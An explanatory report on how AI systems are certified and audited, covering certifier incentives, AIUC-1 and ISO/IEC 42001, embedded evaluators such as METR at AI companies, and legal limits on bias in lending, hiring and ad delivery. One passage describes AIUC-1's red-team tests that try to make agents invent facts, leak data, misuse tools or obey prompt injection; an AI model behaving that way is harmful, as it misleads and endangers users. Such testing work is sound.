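The loan model performs a single task, which makes it relatively easy to certify. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) identifies three advantages of testing such a system. It is clear what to test, because the developer built the model for a known purpose. The evaluator can define the range of inputs the model will receive. Another evaluator with the same data and metric can reproduce the result.

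A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, lacks all three. It may write children's stories for one customer and review contracts for another. Evaluators therefore test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that barely resemble what customers ask of it. Customers also change its behaviour through their instructions and further training. Levy and Perl cite research in which even minor differences in the wording or format of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time.

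The obvious solution is to certify the finished product. If a company turns a general-purpose model into a loan system, a certifier can test that system, with its instructions and data sources, like any other loan model. The certificate would name the version of the underlying model and lapse if the supplier changed that model. Wang and colleagues likewise want regulation to focus mainly on applications. They accept rules for the underlying model only in narrow circumstances, such as when rules for particular uses cannot address a severe risk.

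This approach requires many more certificates, because each product built on the same model needs its own test. It also does not cover people who use the general-purpose model directly for tasks that nobody has certified.

### Local tests, monitoring and expiry

Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the sepsis model on its own patients. Local tests directly address differences between sites, but they are hardest for buyers with the fewest cases. At a hospital where 2% of visits involve sepsis, staff need records from about 5,000 visits to find 100 cases.

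Monitoring continues the test after the system goes live, and it can be much cheaper than the original certification. Suppose the loan model normally errs in 4% of cases, and the bank re-examines 400 random files each quarter. If the bank raises an alarm at 24 or more errors, it will have a false alarm in about one quarter in thirty while the error rate stays at 4%. If the rate doubles to 8%, the bank has about a 95% chance of detecting the change in the first quarter. A sample of 400 is enough here because errors are common and the change is large, but it would be useless for detecting a rise from one failure in 10,000 to two.

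An expiry date limits how long anyone can rely on an old result, but a fixed date is imprecise because drift does not happen on a schedule. A certifier can also specify events that end the certificate early, such as an update or a change in the mix of users.

A certificate can also state where it does not apply and require the system to stop there. Shakhovska and colleagues use the term "competence envelope" for the conditions in which a model's outputs and its explanations both pass their tests. Their monitor checks incoming data without needing the correct answers, and the system gives no answer when conditions move outside the envelope. In their experiments this reduced errors by 28%. Some of that reduction presumably comes from passing hard cases to people, so a bank that adopted the method would need enough loan officers to handle them.

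For the loan model, a simpler rule might be enough. With error rates of 3% for group A and 8% for group B, the overall rate reaches 5% when group B makes up 40% of applicants. The certifier could make the certificate lapse at that point, and the bank could check group B's share every week without re-examining any files. A cautious certifier would set the limit below 40%, because a test with only 300 applicants from group B measures that group's error rate to within about three percentage points.

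## Who certifies AI systems, and how far certificates can be trusted

The developer usually chooses and pays the certifier, so a bank reading a real certificate can't assume that the certifier drew its test cases at random and counted the errors honestly, as the imaginary certifier of the loan model did.

### Who does the checking

In a self-declaration, the developer states that its own system meets a standard. This is quick and cheap, but nobody outside the company has examined the evidence. Workado's claim that its text detector was 98% accurate was a self-declaration.

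A developer can instead hire an outside auditor. The auditor signs the result, but the developer decides what the audit covers and can hire a different auditor next year if it dislikes the findings.

Under accredited certification, the developer still chooses and pays the certifier, but a separate accreditation body has checked that the certifier is competent and can withdraw its approval. Only under inspection by a public body can the developer not choose who does the checking. A government inspector decides what to examine, and a company that gets a strict inspector cannot switch to another. However, taxpayers often pay for these inspections, and governments struggle to hire people who understand AI as well as its developers do.

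A document's title does not reliably show which of these a buyer is getting. "Assurance" is a regulated term in some countries, so the audit software company Caseware calls its product an "evaluation report", one of its executives told the Journal of Accountancy.

### What ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1 cover

ISO/IEC 42001, published in late 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Certifiers check policies, records and risk assessments, and whether senior managers review them. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so the loan developer could hold a certificate while its model got 9% of decisions wrong.

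The main strength of ISO/IEC 42001 is that someone also checks the certifiers. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, lists what certifiers must know about AI. Estonia's standards body, EVS (2025), explains that this standard builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. Those rules forbid certifiers from working as consultants to the companies they certify.

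A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report gives an accountant's opinion on a company's controls over its information systems. Business customers routinely ask software companies for one. The bank could learn from it whether the developer protects applicants' files, but not whether the model reads them correctly. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which writes the criteria, has proposed an update and is taking comments until January 15, 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

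AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up that sells AI insurance, launched it in 2025. Unlike the other two, it requires tests of the AI product itself.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages AI | Controls over information systems | Safeguards and behaviour of an AI agent |
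| Who checks | A certification body | A licensed accountant | AIUC tests; an outside auditor reviews the evidence |
| Who oversees the checkers | Accreditation bodies | The accounting profession and its licensing boards | AIUC |
| Tests of the AI's behaviour | Not required | Not required | Thousands of simulated attacks and failures |
| Repetition | Annual checks in a three-year cycle | Usually annual | Quarterly tests and an annual audit |

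AIUC-1 comes closest to performance certification, but its tests mostly check for misbehaviour, such as leaking data or inventing facts. An agent that handles loan applications could pass them and still reject applicants who should be approved.

### How a company gets an AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. According to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide from the voice AI company ElevenLabs, these break down into 130 controls. Half are mandatory and half depend on what the agent does, so a voice agent, for example, faces different tests from one that writes code.

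Certification has four stages and typically takes four to eight weeks:

1. The company settles which agent the certificate will cover and identifies gaps in its safeguards.
2. The company fills the gaps. Schellman, the first firm that AIUC authorised as an auditor, describes AIUC's own team as helping with this work.
3. AIUC tests the live system. It tries to make the agent invent facts, leak data, misuse its software tools or obey malicious instructions hidden in text (an attack known as prompt injection).
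4. The auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. According to Sensiba, another audit firm, the evidence includes the agent's code, configuration and logs.

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts twelve months. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter and can update the standard just as often, which suits products that change within weeks. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a review by Zeltser, a security executive, advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results as well, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

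ElevenLabs was the first voice AI company to earn the certificate. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and ElevenLabs says the results confirmed their "robustness for enterprise deployment". But ElevenLabs does not say in its announcement how many tests the agents failed. Even if they passed every one, an average of 417 tests per category would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in a typical category was below about 0.7%. This bound assumes the tests resembled a random sample of real conversations, but AIUC models them on known AI failures. A prospective customer could ask for the audit report, which gives more detailed results.

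The certificate also does not automatically cover the agents that customers build on ElevenLabs's platform. Limebear says these agents start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, certified its agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests. The quick certification may mean that the platform is well designed or that the standard is not very demanding. Knowing how many applicants fail would help distinguish between these explanations.

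Certification also gives access to insurance. ElevenLabs has a policy that covers mistakes by its voice agents, such as giving a customer incorrect information. AIUC's tests provide data for pricing such a policy.

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Combining the two makes sense because a company can secure its servers well and still sell an unreliable agent. The offering also brings in the accounting profession, which has long-established rules on auditors' independence, although those rules have always allowed companies to choose and pay their own accountants.

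### Criticisms of AIUC-1

Zeltser's first concern is that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, and with which tools and data. A bank could buy a loan agent from a certified vendor and later find that the certificate covers only the vendor's customer-service chatbot. Some safety and society controls also require judgement, and a vendor can satisfy them with documents alone.

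The vendor also chooses its auditor. Zeltser points out that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" reports have damaged confidence in SOC 2. AIUC limits this problem by running the technical tests itself, so a vendor can't shop around for easier ones. But AIUC also decides who may audit for AIUC-1. It approved Schellman and Sensiba itself, whereas an outside accreditation body approved Schellman to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001.

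The most serious criticism concerns AIUC's several roles. It writes the standard, helps applicants prepare, tests their agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate qualifies them for. The security commentator Zack Korman argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC openly describes its business as "certification, auditing, and insurance for AI agents" in a press release from KPMG, one of its certified customers.

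AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when certified agents fail. This argument is good to the extent that AIUC bears the losses. If another insurer pays the claims and AIUC earns a commission on each policy, a careless certificate would hurt AIUC's reputation and future business but cost it little at first. AIUC could strengthen its case by publishing what share of each claim it pays, how many applicants fail, and how often certified agents cause losses.

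### When the audited company pays

A certifier paid by the developers it assesses can have a financial reason to approve a bad model. Suppose it has twenty clients, each worth the same to it. If it refuses to certify a bad model, it loses one client. If it certifies the model and gets caught, it loses its accreditation and all twenty. Refusing is the better business decision only if the chance of getting caught is above one in twenty. For a certifier with four clients, that chance must be above one in four, so the threat of losing accreditation is a weaker deterrent in an industry with only a few large developers. Many auditors are honest regardless, but a company that can choose its auditor may choose one who isn't.

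The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where large polluting factories had to submit annual reports from private environmental auditors. Each factory chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this system for about half of 473 factories, picked at random. The experiment lasted two years and made several changes at once:

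- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

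The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than many claims about AI. A second certifier could run the loan model on fresh applications and compare the error rates, much as the engineers remeasured the smoke, but an auditor's opinion that a company has a sound safety culture would be much harder to recheck.

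Lax certification can also attract untrustworthy applicants. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) compared websites that displayed a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with other sites, using ratings from a service that looked for spam, malicious downloads and similar problems. Of the certified sites, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of all the sites tested. Edelman attributed this to the seal being easy to get and most valuable to sites that visitors had reason to distrust. Sites with a stricter seal, from the Better Business Bureau, were somewhat safer than average.

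TRUSTe's seals vouched for privacy practices, not for the absence of malicious software, so they were not necessarily false. A visitor could easily miss that distinction. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had also skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013, and the company paid $200,000 to settle the case. A quarterly retest of an AI system likewise protects buyers only if somebody carries it out.

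A much more harmful failure involved breast implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system under European law. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited the factory eight times, always with advance notice, and never examined the implants or the company's business records. PIP was filling many implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before visits. By the time French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP's implants.

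A conflict of interest is only part of the explanation, because PIP also deceived its certifier and the rules were weak. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty at the time to make surprise visits, test implants or examine business records, unless they had evidence that something was wrong. But PIP's purchase records could have shown that it was buying too little approved silicone for the number of implants it sold. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has a similar weakness, because a developer can show an auditor excellent procedures for testing its models without following them for the model it sells.

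### Assessors inside AI companies

Outsiders cannot check the safety claims of the most advanced AI developers without access to secret information. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to six staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee.

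METR's staff have desks in Anthropic's offices, company equipment and access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR can publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can remove material that it decides falls into predefined categories of sensitive information.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A warning about a model is much less useful if it is delayed until after the model's release.

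An early test of Anthropic's terms came on November 5, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

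This external review was better than a self-declaration because people outside Anthropic had seen the evidence and could say what was missing. But readers could not check most of the evidence. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it harder to rely on one assessor's judgement. A second assessor with the same access could reach its own conclusions without publishing any secrets.

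Redaction on this scale is avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Except where the report noted otherwise, no further redactions were important to its conclusions. Evidence about the pace of research is presumably more valuable to competitors than evidence about these risks.

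Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and too many personal connections to the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. A month later, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings, which answers part of Gyges's criticism. But unlike a bank examiner, METR has no legal powers and needs the company's permission to return.

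None of these arrangements is performance certification, because METR does not test a model against a pass mark and declare that it has passed. Results would also be hard to compare across companies. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said in October that inconsistent methods make evaluations difficult to compare, and that an assessor who tests only a model may miss the effect of the software around it. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence.

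### Private certifiers with a government licence

Licensed verifiers, one of Allen's four proposals, would give governments a role without requiring them to run the tests. A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as protecting children or keeping AI under human control. It would then license private certifiers, often called independent verification organisations, to develop detailed standards and check AI companies against them. In most versions, taking part would be voluntary, and companies that passed would gain some protection in court.

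The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and the policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a version he calls "private governance". The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes how far it had got by the summer of 2026:

- California's SB 813 would have let developers earn a shield from liability by meeting the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. It failed in the 2026 session.
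- Connecticut passed a law that creates a pilot scheme with up to five licensed certifiers. Certification would help a company in court but would not shield it entirely.
- Virginia told a state commission to study the idea.
- In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed certifiers.

The strongest argument for this approach is that governments know less about AI than its developers do and write rules too slowly. A private certifier can hire specialists at market salaries and revise its tests when a new kind of failure appears. Competition gives it a reason to find cheaper and better methods. The government can concentrate on overseeing a handful of certifiers and withdraw the licence of any that performs badly. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* also stresses that the builder, the tester and the body that sets the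 goals would be separate. AIUC-1 separates these roles less clearly.

Fathom's proposal would use legal protection to encourage companies to volunteer for certification. According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, a court would presume that a certified company had met a heightened standard of care, and the person suing would have to prove otherwise. This could make a difficult case harder for a rejected loan applicant. In an ordinary negligence claim, she would already have to prove that the developer was careless. Under the proposal, she would also have to overcome a certificate based on tests she may never see. A developer certified by a strict certifier probably was careful and deserves some protection, but the applicant would suffer for a lax certifier's mistake.

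AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers, as Gujarat's factories did. Critics often compare such certifiers to credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them, and could switch agencies if they disliked the result. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

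The ratings also had legal value. Regulations let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, so a high rating was worth having even if nobody was sure it was accurate. A certificate that limits liability would be valuable to AI developers for the same reason. Reputation alone would then be a weak check on certifiers, because developers would be paying for legal protection as well as a trustworthy opinion.

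The comparison is imperfect because a regulator could retest a certified loan model the following week. A rating agency had to predict how mortgages would perform in a housing crash, and its errors became obvious only when one came. The danger is greater for claims about catastrophic risk, where a mistaken certificate might go unnoticed until the catastrophe and a certifier might have only a few very large clients.

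AI Frontiers would require liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money when they assess a developer. That improves the incentive, but developers could still look for the least demanding insurer, as buyers of cyber insurance did. It would be more direct to keep the licensed certifiers and adopt the changes that worked in Gujarat. Developers would pay into a central fund, the regulator would assign certifiers at random, and a second team would retest a sample of the systems they approved. Connecticut could try this with five certifiers and publish how often the retests disagreed with the certificates. Random assignment would work much better where developers need a certificate to sell their systems, because a developer assigned a strict certifier can drop out if certification is voluntary.

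## Limits on bias: measures, thresholds and compliance

Even a certifier that tests the loan model honestly, and finds an error rate of 3% for group A and 8% for group B, has not established whether the gap is too large or whether error rates are the right thing to compare. Until somebody decides both, nobody can check a claim to be free of racial or gender bias, such as the one the FTC challenged in IntelliVision's advertising. (Bias here means unequal results for groups of people, not the political slant that US federal purchasing rules address.)

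Laws differ in how far they decide what gap between groups is acceptable. A duty to measure and publish would make the bank report its figures for both groups, but the bank could keep using the model whatever the figures were. A duty of reasonable care would make it take sensible steps against discrimination, and a court or regulator would judge afterwards whether it had done enough. A numerical cap sets the largest permitted gap in advance. Strictly, only a cap is a bias limit, though people often use the phrase for all three.

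### Approval rates and the four-fifths guideline

The usual measure in American employment law is the selection-rate ratio, which is the share of applicants selected from the less successful group divided by the share selected from the most successful group. If the loan model approves 60% of applicants from group A and 45% from group B, the ratio is 45/60, or 0.75.

Under the four-fifths guideline, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral falls more heavily on one group, whether or not anyone intended it. Four federal agencies adopted the guideline in 1978. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software, describes it as a rule of thumb. A low ratio is a reason to investigate, and an employer can still defend its hiring test by showing that the test measures something the job requires. The loan model's ratio of 0.75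 would also need an explanation, but it would not prove discrimination.

The ratio is easy to calculate because it does not require knowing which decisions were right, but it can mislead. An employer that hires five of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.6, but hiring one more of the ten women would raise it to 0.8. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 92% of another has a high ratio of 0.94, although it refuses the second group four times as often.

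### Why a model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another

Error rates seem a better measure of bias than refusal rates, since a group with a larger share of applicants who would default will be refused more often even if every decision is correct. But there is more than one kind of error rate, and making one equal across groups can make another unequal.

To see why, suppose errors are counted by repayment instead of by the loan officers' review, and the bank somehow knows whether each refused applicant would have repaid. The model labels applicants low-risk and approves them, or high-risk and refuses them. In both groups, 10% of the low-risk applicants default, and 60% of the high-risk ones would have defaulted. This makes the model calibrated, meaning that a given label or score implies the same risk in either group. If everyone were approved, 30% of group A and 37.5% of group B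 would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, and will repay | 3,780 | 1,215 |
| Approved, but will default | 420 | 135 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 1,120 | 660 |
| Refused, and would have defaulted | 1,680 | 990 |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 23% | 35% |
| Share of defaulters approved | 20% | 12% |

The model's labels mean the same thing for everyone, but good borrowers in group B are about 1.5 times as likely to be refused as those in group A.

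Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that this follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be a group's default rate, *v* the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, and *m* the share of defaulters whom the model approves by mistake. For every defaulter it refuses, the model also refuses (1 − *v*)/*v* good borrowers. The share of good borrowers it refuses is therefore

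*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, this share must differ too. Chouldechova studied a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists had called it biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to get a high-risk label. Its maker replied that a high-risk label meant much the same for both groups, and the journalists and the maker were both broadly right.

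Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give each person a probability. Suppose defaulters have an average score of *x* and good borrowers an average score of *y*, and that these averages are the same in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its default rate, so

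*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*.

This can hold for two different values of *p* only if *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, in which case the model predicts perfectly. An imperfect model therefore cannot meet all the fairness criteria at once when default rates are unequal.

The bank could refuse the same share of good borrowers in both groups by approving about 580 more applicants from group B. If it picked them at random from those it had refused, its approval rate for group B would rise to 64%, higher than for group A. A quarter of the approved applicants in group B would then default, compared with a tenth in group A. Meeting a cap on one measure can therefore require the bank to breach a cap on another.

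The most relevant figure for a loan applicant is probably the share of good borrowers the bank refuses, but the bank cannot observe it. This gives regulators a practical reason to use approval rates, even though they are a cruder measure of unfairness.

### Meta's cap on housing advertisements

The most detailed numerical cap on an AI system came from a lawsuit, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. In its June 2022 complaint, summarised on its case page, the Justice Department alleged that Meta's system for choosing who sees housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Under a settlement that month, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty, and agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System".

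Under the settlement, Meta compares the people who see an ad with its eligible audience, the users who fit the advertiser's criteria. Variance is roughly the share of an ad's showings that Meta would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience (weighted by how many ads they usually see) but get 42% of the showings, the variance is 8%. When the variance is too high, Meta's system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users.

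The cap applies to the proportion of ads with a low variance, so some ads may exceed it. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these figures for ads with more than 1,000 showings between May and August 2024:

| Measure | Required share of ads | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
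| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The targets were lower at first. In Guidehouse's first report, for example, 82.6% of ads had to have a variance of 10% or less for sex. The Justice Department announced that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026.

Meta proposed and paid the outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, with the department's consent. Guidehouse's results matched Meta's exactly, but it calculated them from totals that Meta supplied, which weakens the confirmation. Guidehouse also tested Meta's calculations on artificial data and found that the results depended partly on how Meta estimated users' race from their surnames and postcodes.

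The same problem would affect the loan model, because outside mortgage lending, American lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race. Suppose one in five people the bank classes as group B really belong to group A, and one in ten it classes as group A belong to group B. If the misclassified people are otherwise typical of their own groups, the measured approval rates become 58.5% and 48%. The ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.82, and the model passes because of the bank's misclassifications.

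Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system without Meta's help. They ran 36 pairs of otherwise identical ads, with the system switched on for one ad in each pair. They switched it on by labelling ads for other things, such as golf and hair products, as housing ads. Without the system, the variance for race was above 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The improvement was large, although they had to estimate the eligible audience from the ads that ran with the system on, which probably makes the system look somewhat better than it is.

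For the same budget, ads with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person cost 12% more to reach. Four of six tests of a hair-product ad showed levelling down, in which both groups saw the ad less. The settlement allows this because it limits the gap between groups but does not regulate how many people see an ad.

Imana and colleagues found two other gaps in the targets:

- **They count showings instead of people.** An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero if the eligible audience is evenly divided.
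- **They count every ad equally, whatever its size.** In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of all showings. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet its 81% target for race while ignoring most of what people see. There is no evidence that it did.

Their results also suggest that a legally binding numerical target matters. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which it had no legal target. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as housing, about 43% to 44% of its showings went to Black users. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% without the system. These figures come from one ad shown to three audiences, so they are weak evidence about Meta's job and credit ads in general.

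### New York City's audits without a cap

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish selection-rate ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined, and notify applicants that it uses the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply while publishing a ratio of 0.4, though it may be breaking other discrimination laws.

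For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule people. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not. Since employers decide for themselves whether they qualify, an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, falls outside its scope or has no such tool. The study calls this "null compliance".

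In the theory of unravelling, buyers assume the worst about a seller that stays silent. Job applicants in New York cannot assume the worst about a silent employer, because silence has too many innocent explanations. The high published ratios are equally hard to interpret, because the tools may be fair or employers with bad results may have kept them private. The study puts the highest possible fine at $547,500 a year, and an employer might reasonably fear that publishing a low ratio would lead to a more expensive discrimination suit.

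The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations at the same companies, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list inconsistent handling of complaints and few proactive checks among the causes. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement will produce more audits, but applicants will still have no right to a tool that meets any particular standard.

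### Colorado's insurance rules and AI Act

A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. The state's first rules under it required life insurers to manage and document the risk of such discrimination, and Colorado extended those rules to car and health insurers in 2025.

A separate draft from September 2023 would require life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses and compare approval rates. If the insurer found a statistically significant gap of five percentage points or more, it would have to test which of its data caused the gap, though the gap alone would not be a violation. The draft also set a 5% threshold for differences in premiums. The proposal was still a draft in 2025.

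A threshold in percentage points can produce a different result from one based on a ratio. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 92% of another passes the four-fifths guideline, but its six-point gap would trigger further tests under Colorado's draft. A lender that approves 10% of one group and 6% of another would fail the guideline, with a ratio of 0.6, but avoid the tests because its gap is only four points.

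Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was broader and set no numerical limits on bias. It would have required developers and deployers of systems it classed as high-risk to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to assess their systems every year. The state delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026, but the Act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and a federal magistrate judge froze enforcement while the case was pending, as LawFuel recounts. On May 14 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which had passed 57–6 in the House and 34–1 in the Senate. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change to wider concerns about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws.

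Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It requires disclosure and record-keeping and gives consumers certain rights, but it drops the earlier law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the annual assessments (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

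Other states disagree about whether unequal results alone break the law. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. California's employment rules of October 2025 apply the state's discrimination law to automated tools and make an employer's testing for bias relevant to its defence. New Jersey adopted general rules on disparate impact in December 2025. Texas, by contrast, prohibits building or using AI with the intent to discriminate, and its law specifies that disparate impact alone does not prove intent. None of these states sets a numerical limit on bias.

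### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in their guidance, regulation and enforcement. This directly affects the loan model because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. Since 1977, those rules had referred to an "effects test", under which a neutral lending policy could be unlawful because of its results. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the CFPB removed the test, effective July 21, 2026. By then, the agency had stopped looking for disparate impact and was focusing on direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

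A developer seldom leaves evidence that it intended its model to refuse more people from group B. Under the CFPB's new reading, the bank's ratio of 0.75 would not violate the Act on its own. NCLC, a consumer group, objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the CFPB has overturned 50 years of consistent interpretation. In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, Greenberg Traurig writes that it is unclear whether courts will accept the change.

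Federal agencies are moving to drop the four-fifths guideline in employment. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines containing it are unconstitutional. Mondaq reports that under the department's approach, courts would presume that hiring tests are job-related, and employers would be liable only for "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness". The federal government's personnel office dropped the guidelines from its own hiring rules in July. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces discrimination law at work, planned to rescind the relevant parts in November, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

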